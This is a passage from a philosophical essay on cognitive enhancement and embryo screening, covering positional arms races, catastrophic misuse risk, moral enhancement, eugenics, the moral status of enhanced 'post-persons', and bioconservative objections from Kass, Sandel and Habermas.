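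The first point is true of some drugs, but embryo screening has no such tendency, because what a couple gains depends on the number of embryos and the quality of the score. Nor does a continuum prevent domination. Wealth is also a continuum, and the people at the top of it have most of the power. As for men and women, they have lived together for a long time, but for most of it men denied women the vote and much else. Public funding is a better answer to the inequality objection. (Whether people with much better minds would also deserve more rights is a separate question.)

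### The arms race

Even if every family could afford enhancement, they might all be wasting their money, because some benefits of intelligence are positional goods, whose value to a person depends on having more of them than other people do.

Suppose two families each have one child, and both want the same university place, which is worth 10 to whichever family gets it. Enhancement costs 2. An enhanced child always beats an unenhanced one, and if the children are equal, the university tosses a coin, so each family can expect 5. The first number in each cell is what family A can expect, and the second is what family B can expect:

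| | B declines | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **A declines** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A enhances** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Family A is better off by 3 if it enhances its child, whatever family B does, and the same is true for B. So both families pay for enhancement. Their children have the same chances as before, and each family ends up with 3 instead of 5.

Now suppose that each enhanced child grows up to invent things that are worth 3 to each family:

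| | B declines | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **A declines** | 5, 5 | 3, 11 |
| **A enhances** | 11, 3 | 9, 9 |

Both families still enhance, but now they end up with 9 instead of the 5 they would have had if neither did. Enhancing both children is better than enhancing neither whenever their inventions together are worth more to each family than the cost of 2. In a country with millions of families, the average child's inventions could justify the expense even if they were worth only a tiny amount to each other family.

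In the second table, a family that refuses is still worse off if the other family enhances, getting 3 instead of the 5 it would get if nobody did. Enhancement can therefore be good for society as a whole but leave those who decline worse off than before. They would break even only if the other child's inventions were worth 5 to them.

*Enhancement and Cheating* (2008) argues that intelligence is not just a positional good. Sharper surgeons, pilots and scientists do their jobs better, which benefits other people, and even students get more from education than a place in a ranking. That seems right, and it means the second table is closer to the truth than the first. But *Enhancement and obsolescence* describes a race between people born at different times. If each year's enhancements are better than the last, people may find that those born just a few years later are far more capable, and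 it might be rational to prefer that some enhancements not exist at all. The paper says this depends on how fast the technology improves and whether people can update what they have. Embryo screening looks bad on both counts, because the estimated gain from choosing among ten embryos has roughly doubled since 2019, and the choice can't be updated once the embryo has become a person.

### Are clever people better neighbours?

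The best case that intelligence benefits other people comes from two advocates of enhancement. Anomaly and Jones (2020), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects*, argue that a person's prosperity depends heavily on the abilities of those around them. (Anomaly's present job at Herasight gives him a commercial interest in the conclusion.)

Their experimental evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the first table above. People play it with the same partner over many rounds. Each player does better in any single round by cheating, but both do better over time if neither cheats. Four experiments have tested whether pairs with a higher average IQ cooperate more. The correlation was positive in all four and statistically significant in three. In the most recent, students took an IQ test and returned another day to play. The researchers had matched high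 scorers with high scorers and low with low, without telling the students. The high-scoring pairs were much more likely to cooperate all the time.

The researchers chose who played with whom, but they could not vary the players' intelligence. High scorers are also more patient on average and may have had more practice at similar games. So the experiments show that clever pairs cooperate more, but only suggest that making people cleverer would have the same effect.

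The evidence about whole societies is weaker. Anomaly and Jones cite studies finding that countries with higher average test scores have less corruption, more market-oriented policies and more complex economies, even after adjusting for some other differences. But good governments also build schools and feed children properly, which raises test scores, so the causation could easily run the other way. On innovation, they point out that people with higher IQs are more willing to invest in shares, which helps to finance risky new companies, but this falls well short of showing that a few extra IQ points would produce more inventions.

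Crime is similar. Convicted criminals score below average on IQ tests, but they are also more likely to have grown up poor and left school early, and smarter offenders may avoid getting caught.

Anomaly and Jones say that intelligent people are not nicer as a rule. They cooperate because they can see that it will benefit them in future dealings. This is reassuring about neighbours and business partners, but less so about someone who wants to release a deadly virus and expects no future dealings.

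### One in a billion

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that people wicked enough to kill millions give us a reason to be wary of cognitive enhancement. Neither is a bioconservative, and Savulescu favours embryo selection. They claim that it is much easier to do great harm than equal good. As science advances, smaller and smaller groups will be able to kill millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed this up. Some people will be wicked enough to do it, even if they are a tiny share of the population, and a treatment that would make everyone sufficiently moral is unlikely to exist soon. They conclude that scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and that enhancement makes this worse still. Harris (2010) quotes their argument in full in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* before attacking it.

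Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Any driver could kill several people today by ploughing into a crowd, but most drivers will never have the chance to save that many. People can save lives only when others are already in danger and they are in the right place to help. Persson and Savulescu also compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a single card but stands only if most of the cards stay in place.

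Harris calls the claim absurd. He points out that in 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, probably saved all 290 people on a flight to Detroit by overpowering a bomber in a few moments, and that nurses can vaccinate a queue of children in minutes. Persson and Savulescu reply that rescues like Schuringa's are very rare. They add that the World Health Organization needed ten years and a campaign in every country to eradicate smallpox, while a few people could restart the disease much faster by releasing the virus at airports.

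They have the stronger argument on this point. But they are wrong to add that killing someone does more harm than saving her does good. Their reason is that a rescuer is responsible for only one of the many things she needs to go on living. Earlier in the same paper, however, they define a benefit as making someone better off than she would have been without the action. By that definition, rescuing a woman who would otherwise have drowned gives her the rest of her life, which is what drowning her would have taken away. Their argument holds without this claim, because it is enough that opportunities to kill are more common than opportunities to save and that nobody can reverse an extinction.

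Some invented numbers show how the danger grows. Suppose each person capable of causing a global catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of doing so over their lifetime, independently of everyone else. If there are *N* such people, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^N

If each person capable of causing a catastrophe independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them would is about 1 percent with 10 million such people and about 63 percent with 1 billion.

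These figures also allow a rough estimate for modest enhancement. Suppose only people with an IQ above 145 are capable, and that scores have the same distribution everywhere. Then about 11 million of the world's 8 billion people are capable, and the risk is 1.1 percent. If everyone gained 6.5 points, about 41 million would be capable, and the risk would be 4 percent. If instead nobody became cleverer but the methods became simple enough for anyone with an IQ above 130, about 180 million would be capable, and the risk would be nearly 17 percent. On these assumptions, making dangerous technology easier to use would raise the risk much more than making people a little more intelligent. But enhancement might also make the technology easier to use, by speeding up the science.

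The weakest assumption is that each person's chance of causing a catastrophe stays the same. Harris thinks intelligence is our best means of defence, because cleverer scientists would find vaccines sooner and get better at deflecting asteroids. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a "global village" will have its village idiots. Some catastrophes would be accidents, and more capable people should have fewer of them. Defenders would also far outnumber attackers, since nearly everyone who became more intelligent would want the world to survive.

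It is unclear whether that would be enough. To bring the risk with a billion capable people back down to 1 percent, defenders would have to stop about 99 of every 100 attempts. A virus with an incubation period of one or two weeks could spread widely before anyone noticed it. On the other hand, Persson and Savulescu's example of a disease with no practical vaccine was Ebola, and regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. Better defences are possible, but this one took years to develop, and an attacker could strike before a defence was ready.

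### Could people be made more moral?

Persson and Savulescu's solution is moral enhancement, which means strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice, through biomedical treatments as well as traditional education. In 2008 they wrote that safe and effective treatments should be compulsory. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017), they are more cautious, admitting that the science is in its infancy and that people could misuse the treatments. They still think it could be justifiable to give the treatments to children without consent.

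Their most interesting candidate was oxytocin, a hormone that increases trust and generosity, but it may do so only towards members of one's own group. In experiments, people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice one person to save others if that person was of a different race. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* raises the same difficulty about empathy in general. A more empathetic person may treat their own group better but retaliate more harshly against outsiders, which would be dangerous in a treatment meant to prevent wars.

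Harris objects that a person who cannot do wrong is not free, and deserves no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can be free even though their actions have causes, then someone whose moral reasons always move her to act well is as free as a naturally good person. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines our choices, then no treatment could fully determine them, and we would remain free. The second half of this answer is too quick, because a treatment might take away much of people's freedom while leaving them some. But it is hard to regret losing the freedom to commit mass murder, and Harris's remark that he would not sacrifice freedom for survival will persuade few people.

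The practical objections are more serious. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that moral enhancement depends on the same scientific progress that cognitive enhancement would speed up. Harris adds that people die every day from causes that faster science might have prevented. Persson and Savulescu say they don't want to halt cognitive enhancement, and that we should pursue both kinds of enhancement at once. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose pursuing both in stages. Scientists working on moral enhancement would get cognitive enhancement first. Once they developed a safe moral treatment, anyone else who wanted to become more intelligent would have to take it.

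With the same invented numbers, a treatment that halved everybody's chance of causing a catastrophe would lower the risk with a billion capable people only from 63 to 39 percent. To lower it to 1 percent, the treatment would have to cut each person's chance by 99 percent. The people who most needed the treatment would also be the most determined to avoid it, and those who were already clever enough would have no reason to apply for Gordon and Ragonese's scheme.

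### Eugenics and the pressure to take part

Governments have tried to breed more intelligent populations. In the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them because officials considered them "feeble-minded". Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and later murdered disabled people in large numbers. Voluntary schemes did less harm and achieved little. Bostrom and Roache recount that Robert Graham opened a sperm bank to breed children from Nobel laureates, had trouble persuading the laureates to donate, and settled for promising young scientists. The bank closed in 1999.

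Defenders of embryo screening reply that coercion made eugenics monstrous, and that parents who choose an embryo coerce no one. This is an important difference, but companies and neighbours can put pressure on people too. Fechtel describes how Nucleus covered New York's subway in the autumn of 2025 with advertisements that read "Have your best baby" and "Have a smarter baby". He accuses the company of deliberately provoking outrage to widen what people find acceptable. D'Agostino describes a sample report card on Nucleus's website that lists "IQ: +2 points" among traits like height and eye colour. She imagined choosing between two embryos and decided in seconds, and it began to bother her only later.

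The argument that clever people benefit their neighbours could make the pressure worse. If my prosperity depends on your child's intelligence, I have a stake in which embryo you choose. Anomaly and Jones accept this implication. They neither trust the state to manage reproduction nor expect uncoordinated parents to raise average ability, so they want to explore how social norms might guide people towards choices that benefit society. A norm is much better than a sterilisation law, but it works through disapproval, which would also fall on parents who refuse screening on religious grounds or cannot face IVF.

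There is also a danger of contempt for people who score low. In 2003 James Watson, who shared the Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, said he would call real stupidity a disease and would like to help the "lower ten percent". Bostrom and Roache take part of this seriously, because people with very low ability may have the most to gain from treatment and be the least likely to ask for it. But they would rather allow treatments that improve people's lives without first declaring those people ill. That seems more humane, and it would also remove drug companies' incentive to invent diseases to get their products approved.

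### If enhancement were safe and free for everyone

The objections about side effects and cost would disappear, and the one about the child's consent would be much weaker if the treatment only improved a generally useful ability.

The arms race would continue, because the families in the first table would lose the same amount through their taxes. Only benefits to other people can make the race worthwhile, and the evidence for those benefits is encouraging but mostly correlational. People who declined would also face more pressure, since they could no longer give the cost as their reason.

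Raising intelligence might well increase the risk of catastrophe. A government that gave everyone on Earth 6.5 extra IQ points to be fair would nearly quadruple the number of people above 145. Reserving enhancement for a few carefully chosen scientists would add far fewer potential attackers, but it would create the privileged class that Silver feared. Preventing inequality and preventing misuse therefore require opposite policies on access, unless better defences against misuse come first.

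## Would people with enhanced minds count for more than everyone else?

If a runaway trolley were about to kill a person, most people would divert it onto a track where it would kill five sheep instead. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (Clarke and Savulescu, 2021) uses this case to explain a worry about posthumans. Humans eat animals and experiment on them, and usually defend this by saying that humans have higher moral status, meaning that human interests and rights matter more in themselves. The usual explanation for this higher status is that humans have better minds. But then beings whose minds surpassed ours as much as ours surpass those of other animals might have the right to eat us, experiment on us, and let many of us die to save one of themselves.

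The worry that people with enhanced minds would count for more than everyone else is about radical enhancement. Choosing embryos for intelligence doesn't raise it, because the children stay within the human range, and even the philosophers who think a higher moral status is possible regard everyone in that range as equal.

### The threshold view

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that even radical enhancement would raise anyone's moral status. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he starts from the idea that a person is a being who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and answer to them. He treats this capacity as a threshold, so any being that has it has the full status of a person, and having more of it makes no difference. A judge may reason much better than the defendant, but she has no stronger right to life. By the same logic, someone with a vastly enhanced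 mind would be a very capable person with the same moral status as everyone else.

Accountability is a plausible basis for equality, because someone who wants to sacrifice you owes you a reason. Unlike a sheep, you can reject that reason, even if the other party is much cleverer than you.

Buchanan also challenges his opponents to describe the capacity that would give a being higher status than a person. He admits that their failure to do so might only show a lack of imagination.

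### Where does the threshold lie?

The threshold between humans and animals is already hard to place. McMahan (2009) points out in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human. Nobody proposes doing this to a human being whose mental capacities will never exceed a chimpanzee's. If the threshold is the ability to act on reasons, this human being falls below it, and so do babies. Lowering the threshold to include them would mean including chimpanzees too.

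Membership of the human species doesn't solve the problem. Many people accept abortion even though a fetus is human, so they evidently don't think being human is enough to make someone inviolable. Clarke and Savulescu also discuss McMahan's example of a chimpanzee that acquires the mind of a ten-year-old child. The chimpanzee seems to deserve the same protection as the child, and Clarke and Savulescu think some future artificial intelligences might too.

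These are serious difficulties for the threshold view, but they concern beings near the bottom of the range. Doubts about whether a chimpanzee qualifies as a person are no reason to think an adult human would stop qualifying if someone more intelligent existed.

The philosopher David DeGrazia argues that posthumans would have as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, objects that this assumes Buchanan is wrong about the equality of persons. The objection seems fair. Buchanan holds that a sheep has lower status because it can't take part in holding others accountable, and that the size of the gap between its mind and ours is irrelevant.

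### Could there be a second threshold?

McMahan argues that hardly anyone literally believes the common claim that human beings are inviolable, which would leave no room for anyone to have stronger protection. Most people would permit killing one innocent person if that were the only way to prevent a very large number of other killings. Suppose the number required is a thousand. McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who live longer and can enjoy greater well-being. He finds it plausible that killing an ordinary person could be permissible to save only 900 or 950 supra-persons, but that killing a supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

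These numbers may not measure status. Someone who rescues a child instead of a 90-year-old man may think only that the child has more to lose. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) describes a model, which DeGrazia tentatively defends, in which all sentient beings have the same status but some are owed more because their interests are stronger or more numerous. On this model, a supra-person with centuries of happiness ahead of her could take priority without having a higher status.

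Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, questions whether personhood is the last threshold for moral status. He borrows Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement beyond a strong threshold makes any difference to moral status, while beyond a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two students in the intermediate class may differ quite a lot in ability, but one who improves enough will move up.

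The equality of everyone alive today is consistent with either kind of threshold, because nobody has a mind far outside the human range. This is a good reply to Buchanan, but it only shows that higher status is possible. Agar argues that it is also likely by pointing to three levels that many philosophers already accept: rocks have no status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. He thinks it would be surprising if there were no level above ours, since there seems to be no limit to how good practical reasoning could become.

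The three levels of moral status, those of rocks, animals and persons, are weak evidence for a fourth. Each step up adds a new kind of capacity rather than more of an existing one. Animals can feel, and persons can also answer for their actions. Similarly, a person acquires some legal rights at birth and more at 18, but nobody infers that people who reach 300 must acquire a further set.

Agar responds to Buchanan's challenge by arguing that we should expect to be unable to describe the next level of moral status, because if we understood the reasoning that defined it, we could do that reasoning ourselves, however badly, and would already have the status. But McMahan describes two capacities that humans may lack and that might matter morally. One is a kind of free will that many philosophers think humans don't have. The other is the ability to experience someone else's mental states while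 reflecting on them from one's own point of view, which would let a being know exactly what it was doing to its victims.

Neither capacity is just greater intelligence. McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that strengthening our existing abilities would not be enough to give people higher moral status. But he suggests that enhancing many abilities at once might produce new capacities, as self-consciousness emerged from capacities found in animals. This is possible, but it makes higher status a much less predictable result of making people more intelligent.

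McMahan finds it suspicious that a single threshold should place all humans in the top category and all animals below it, a result he calls "too congenial to be true". We should be suspicious of posthumans' opinions about their own status for the same reason. Agar says that if beings with better minds sincerely tell us they have higher status, we should defer to them, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.99 recurring equals 1. But posthumans, unlike mathematicians, would have something to gain, because they would be deciding on their own privileges.

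### One enhanced person or five ordinary people

Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one enhanced person or five ordinary people before they drown. To test moral status alone, assume that all six have equally long and happy lives ahead of them, and that the enhanced person isn't about to make a discovery that would save others. On the threshold view, the crew should rescue the five. This seems right, since the enhanced person's only advantage is that she is cleverer. Nobody thinks a crew should rescue a professor instead of five people who left school at 16.

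The example only partly supports the threshold view. Our intuitions come from dealing with people in the normal range, where weak and strong thresholds give the same answer. A modest difference in status also wouldn't change whom the crew should rescue. If saving 900 supra-persons is as good as saving 1,000 ordinary people, each supra-person counts for about 1.1 of us. Even if the supra-person counted for two, the crew should still rescue the five. They should leave the five to drown only if she counted for more than five people, as a human counts for more than five sheep.

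However, equal status may protect ordinary people less than they would hope. Suppose a rescuer can save either one enhanced person, who would live another 1,000 years, or five ordinary people, who would live another 40 years each. Saving the five would preserve only 200 years of life in total. Someone who thinks only the total years saved matter would therefore rescue the enhanced person, even though all six have the same status. Someone who would rescue the five instead has to hold that each person has an equal claim to rescue, however long they would live.

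Clarke and Savulescu consider what we would owe a posthuman if we didn't know its moral status. They think that if we could save either one human or one posthuman, we should save the posthuman. Morality requires this if posthumans have higher status, and it is at least not wrong if they have the same status.

But if the two are equals, tossing a coin would be fairer, because a rule of always saving the posthuman gives the human no chance. The argument also ignores the possibility that enhancement lowers status, which J. Gray argued for in 2020, according to *Weak transhumanism*.

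With five humans in the water, the argument no longer works, because leaving them to drown would be wrong if everyone has equal status. The crew could weigh the probabilities instead. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the posthuman counts for 100 people and a 95 percent chance that she counts for one. On average she counts for 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95 people, which is more than five, so the crew should save her. But this answer depends on the number 100, which I made up, and nobody knows how to find the right one.

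### What ordinary people might forfeit

Agar thinks it would be wrong to create beings of higher status, whom he calls post-persons, even if they always behaved as morality required. At present, it may be permissible to sacrifice someone in an emergency to save a great many others. But nobody may kill a person in a medical experiment, however useful the results. Agar fears that ordinary people would lose this protection. Post-persons could then perform lethal experiments on them to cure their own diseases, and ordinary people would be ideal subjects because they are so closely related to post-persons.

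Ordinary people would also get little in return. Doctors use rhesus monkeys in research on Parkinson's disease, but would not treat a monkey before a human patient. Agar concludes that, since we have no duty to create post-persons, we should avoid enhancements that might produce them. He thinks a moderate probability of something this bad is reason enough to prevent it, as with climate change.

The argument depends on why it is wrong to sacrifice a person for other people's benefit. If it is wrong because persons can reason and answer for their actions, it will still be wrong after post-persons arrive. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) similarly disputes that enhanced humans would diminish anyone else's status if status depends on a being's own capacities. Agar thinks sacrificing a person is wrong because persons currently have the highest status of anyone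 involved. His evidence is that we are permitted to feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to help people.

These examples fit both explanations equally well, because carrots and monkeys are not persons. Many religious people believe that angels rank above humans, but they don't conclude that angels may experiment on us. Agar has therefore not shown that ordinary people would lose their protection, even if post-persons had a higher status.

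The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several replies alongside Agar's article in 2013. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible, but rejects the comparison with monkeys. Humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. Douglas argues that the right comparison is with a world in which humans treated monkeys only as morality allows, and compensated them whenever morality required it. Monkeys in that world might be no worse off than if humans had never existed.

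Douglas adds that post-persons' lives might be valuable enough to outweigh the harm to everyone else. He asks us to imagine a God-like observer who can create persons in a world that has animals but no persons. The persons would have rich lives but would make the animals worse off. It is not clear that creating them would be wrong. Anyone who became a post-person might also benefit, because others would then need a stronger reason to sacrifice them.

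As Clarke and Savulescu summarise the exchange, Ingmar Persson accused Agar of bias against post-persons. Persson argued that if morality permits post-persons to sacrifice humans, there can be no moral objection when they do. Agar replied that his view of justice, which follows the philosopher John Rawls, puts the interests of the worst off first, and that ordinary people would be the worst off.

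Persson's argument doesn't answer Agar's complaint, which is about the decision to create post-persons, not what they do later. It is reasonable to refuse to help create a situation in which others would be justified in killing you. But if Agar's rule also covers animals, Douglas's observer should never have created human beings, and many people will find that harder to accept.

### How would they behave?

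Agar's assumption that post-persons would behave well makes the philosophical question clearer, but it leaves out what many people fear most, which is that enhanced people might dominate everyone else without having any higher moral status. Clarke and Savulescu point out that the American Declaration of Independence called all men equal in 1776, yet slavery lasted another 89 years. Aristotle had defended slavery by claiming that some people lacked the capacity to deliberate and needed masters. Enhanced people who wanted to rule could make a similar claim, and it would be more persuasive because they really would reason better.

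Clarke and Savulescu are more hopeful. They expect that beings who reason better about morality would be more likely to treat humans properly. This may be true, but people often know what is right and don't do it.

Ordinary people could also lose out without anyone being cruel to them. Stephen Hawking predicted that unimproved humans would be unable to compete with "superhumans" and would die out or become unimportant. Kornienko notes that there is no substantial evidence that our ancestors killed Neanderthals on a massive scale. The Neanderthals seem to have disappeared gradually because they adapted less well to a changing climate, competed with our ancestors for resources, and partly merged with them.

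In 2002 Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed an international treaty to protect the "endangered human" by prohibiting cloning and inheritable alterations. *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?* (Oderberg, 2014) lists them among critics who assume that technology could produce a new species. Oderberg argues that a superhuman species with bodies is impossible, and notes that there are more than twenty competing definitions of a species. The treaty's supporters don't need to settle these questions, because a ban on particular techniques can work without a definition of humanity.

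The bigger problem is that such a ban would cover only some routes to more powerful minds. It would stop parents from editing their embryos' genes, but it might not stop them from choosing among embryos, which alters no DNA, and it would not apply to brain implants or artificial minds. Unless it made exceptions, it would also forbid editing to prevent serious inherited diseases, a use that most Americans accepted in Pew's 2018 survey.

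Governments could instead guarantee every person the same legal rights, whether or not they were enhanced, and by whatever method. This would not require anyone to decide whether Buchanan or Agar is right about moral status. The guarantee would be easier to enact now, while ordinary people still make the laws, but they would have no way to enforce it if the enhanced later became much more powerful than them.

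## Is there something in human nature that enhancement would destroy?

Even if governments guaranteed everyone equal rights and enhanced people respected those rights, bioconservatives would still worry that enhanced people might have lost something that makes a human life worth living. Their favourite illustration is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a future state breeds people to be healthy and content. Leon Kass, a physician who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, wrote in The New Republic (2001) that these people don't read, think, love or govern themselves, and are too dehumanised to notice what they have lost. If Kass is right, the contentment of enhanced people would not be evidence that enhancement had been good for them.

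*Brave New World* is an awkward example to use against raising intelligence, because Huxley's state deliberately stunts most of its embryos so that they will be stupid enough for their jobs. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom 2005) calls this the opposite of what transhumanists want. In *Our Posthuman Future*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, another member of the Council, raises a harder question for his own side. He asks why anyone should care about staying human in the traditional way, when evolution made humans what they are and will presumably go on changing them.

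### Cockroaches and human beings

Kass gave his fullest answer in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, a 2003 lecture published in The New Atlantis. He argues that a creature's species determines its nature. Turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, he says, and trying to turn him into more than a man might too.

The comparison is weak, because the man who becomes a cockroach loses his reason, his language and everyone he loves. Someone who gained new abilities and kept all of these would have much less to regret. But Kass also argues that our given nature is worth defending only if it has something good in it, and he believes it does. He thinks some of the best things in human life exist only because people are needy, limited and mortal. For example, he says that a person who cannot grieve has not loved. He argues that technologies that removed these limits would also destroy the good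 things that depend on them.

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, replies that nobody knows what human nature is. In *Beyond Human Nature* (2007), he asks whether a man turning into a cockroach would stop being human when he lost his skeleton or when he grew hairy legs. The traits we think of as human emerged gradually over tens or hundreds of thousands of years, other primates have many of them to some degree, and our genes have kept changing over the past 15,000 years.

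This shows that human nature has vague boundaries, but so does adulthood, and adults still differ from children. Hughes also ends by listing capacities he wants technology to encourage, including reason, feeling, communication and empathy. A bioconservative could fairly say that this list describes human nature without its unpleasant parts.

Hughes argues more convincingly that human nature would be a poor moral guide even if we could define it. People have inborn tendencies to aggression, racism and selfishness as well as to kindness. Evolution preserved whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not it was good. Buchanan compares evolution to a tinkerer with no morals.

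Kass largely accepts this. He points out that nature's gifts include smallpox and Alzheimer's disease, and he would allow human nature to be improved as long as it remained human nature. But once he has picked out the good parts, the reason to protect them is that they are good, whether or not they are typical of our species. Someone could also value them simply because they are ours, but that is a different argument.

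Fukuyama argues that the good parts of human nature can't be separated from the bad ones. In a 2004 *Foreign Policy* article that called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea, he wrote that people incapable of violence could not defend themselves, and that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. *Reason* magazine replied that humans have always tried to free themselves from their biological constraints. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because earlier advances such as farming and clothing didn't remove jealousy.

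If Fukuyama is right, his argument is most damaging to moral enhancement, since the treatments that Persson and Savulescu hope for would act directly on aggression and loyalty. It applies less clearly to improving memory, because no virtue obviously depends on having a bad one. *The Case for Enhancing People*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Fenton's claim that greater intelligence doesn't threaten emotion, imagination or friendship. This is very plausible for a few extra IQ points, but nobody has experienced radical enhancement.

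Some bioconservatives add that their opponents have a theory of human nature too. The New Atlantis' *Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos* traces the case for enhancement back to John Locke and other modern philosophers, who saw people as radically free selves whose noblest activity is conquering a purposeless natural world. This is a reasonable criticism of anyone who says humans are whatever they choose to be. But parents don't need a theory of the self to want their daughter to have a better memory, just as they don't need one to send her to school.

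### Repugnance

Kass is also known for arguing that disgust can be wise. Kass (1998) makes this argument in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, which is about human cloning rather than intelligence. He points out that we are certain incest and cannibalism are wrong, although no argument seems to fully justify our horror. He concludes that the lack of a good argument against cloning doesn't discredit people's revulsion, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to dismiss a widespread revulsion. He admits that revulsion is not itself an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. Hughes replies that people who wanted to ban interracial marriage appealed to the same feeling.

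Even if repugnance counts as evidence, Kass's argument is hard to apply to intelligence, because it requires widespread revulsion. Most of the Americans Awad and colleagues asked said they would test their embryos for low IQ. Kass himself seemed less sure about enhancement than about cloning. In the 2003 lecture he wrote mostly of "disquiet" and conceded that it would be hard to say what was wrong with any individual's choice.

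### Knowing physics without learning it

Kass asks whether he would know physics if computer chips in his brain downloaded a physics textbook. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), by the President's Council on Bioethics, gives the example of a child who does her arithmetic homework with a calculator and gets the right answers but doesn't learn long division.

Kass argues that a good life consists in doing things well, not just in having good results. A student who practises can see how her efforts improve her, but a drug or an implant improves her without her taking part, by a process that means nothing to her. He concludes that the achievements that follow are not fully hers.

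Being able to recite a physics textbook would not make Kass a physicist, whether he relied on a chip or had learned the book by heart. If he could also solve new problems and explain his solutions, it would be unreasonable to deny that he knew physics, even if he had come to know it in a strange way. More importantly, making people more intelligent doesn't give them ready-made knowledge. A child with a better memory still has to learn long division herself.

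Kass accepts that if Ritalin or coffee makes him more alert, he is still the one who learns, and that a drug that steadies a surgeon's hand isn't cheating. So by his standard, today's stimulants may well be acceptable, and his argument about achievement gives little reason to object to embryo screening. It is mainly an objection to hypothetical implants that would supply ready-made knowledge. A student who gets a chatbot to write her essay has more in common with a child who uses a calculator than a student who takes modafinil does.

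In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king makes a similar complaint about writing, predicting that it will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. He was partly right, since few people today can recite an epic poem, but hardly anyone thinks literacy was a mistake. Kass could reply that a child takes an active part in learning to read. That distinguishes reading from taking a pill, but it doesn't distinguish an enhanced child from any other gifted child, because no child takes an active part in receiving her genes.

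### The child as a gift

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher who also served on the Council, thinks the problem is the attitude behind enhancement. In a working paper that Kass quotes, he calls this attitude "hyper-agency", an ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our desires. In his view, our talents are not wholly our own doing, and recognising this makes us humble about what we may change. He thinks people who set out to design their children or themselves have lost that humility, and that this is a fault even if the child comes to no harm.

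Kass sympathises with the argument that we should be grateful for what we are given, but finds it incomplete. Malaria is as much a part of the given world as musical talent, and we can't decide from gratitude alone which gifts to accept, which to improve by training and which to fight.

The Council applied a similar idea to genetic testing. It observed that parents love their children as they are, yet do everything they can to change them. Prenatal screening, it argued, threatens this balance by suggesting that a child must meet certain conditions to be born. Parents may stop seeing a child as an unconditionally welcome gift and start seeing her as a product they can accept or reject. Getting what they want may only make them want a better one. In 2003, the Council thought that selecting embryos for traits with many genetic causes faced large and perhaps insurmountable practical problems.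 Companies now sell such selection, so this worry is more urgent than the Council expected.

The philosopher Frances Kamm, whom The New Atlantis quotes in reply, says that choosing traits in advance doesn't show a lack of love, because no conscious being exists yet who could feel rejected. A parent can reasonably look for good qualities in a new person and go on loving her if some of them disappear. Similarly, a woman may hope to marry a witty man and still love him when he is no longer witty.

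The same article cites a study which found that IVF children and their parents are as well adjusted as other families. This is good evidence that conceiving a child in a laboratory doesn't spoil a parent's love. But it has little bearing on the Council's worry, because most couples use IVF to have a child at all, rather than a clever one.

Besides objecting that a designed child can't argue with her genes, Jürgen Habermas argues in *The Future of Human Nature* that each person needs to see herself as the author of her own life and as everyone else's equal by birth. A designed child would have to share that authorship with her designers. Most children gradually outgrow their dependence on their parents, but she could never reverse her relationship with her designers. Kass similarly says that clones could not think of themselves as a surprise to the world.

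Nobody chooses the genes they start with, yet people still direct their own lives. Parents who use embryo screening don't design their child, since they only choose among embryos that arose by chance. Extensive gene editing would come much closer to the design Habermas fears. But a daughter may feel that her parents designed her even when they didn't, and a company that advertises "your best baby" makes that easier for her to believe.

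Arguments that enhancement seeks mastery over children, who should be accepted as gifts, would also condemn some kinds of education. Sandel accepts this, because he sees the same drive in parents who plan every hour of their children's lives. This is consistent, but it means he is objecting to a style of parenting rather than to enhancement itself. A couple who choose the highest-scoring embryo and then leave their son alone may be less guilty of that style than a couple who have never heard of polygenic scores but start drilling their son for entrance exams when he is four.

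Medicine is harder to exempt from this objection than Kass thinks. He says that doctors help the body heal itself rather than master nature, but vaccines give healthy children a resistance to polio that they didn't have before. The Council says that vaccination improves a "limited human capacity", but accepts it because its purpose is to protect health. By that reasoning, whether a treatment is acceptable depends on its purpose, not on whether it changes human nature.

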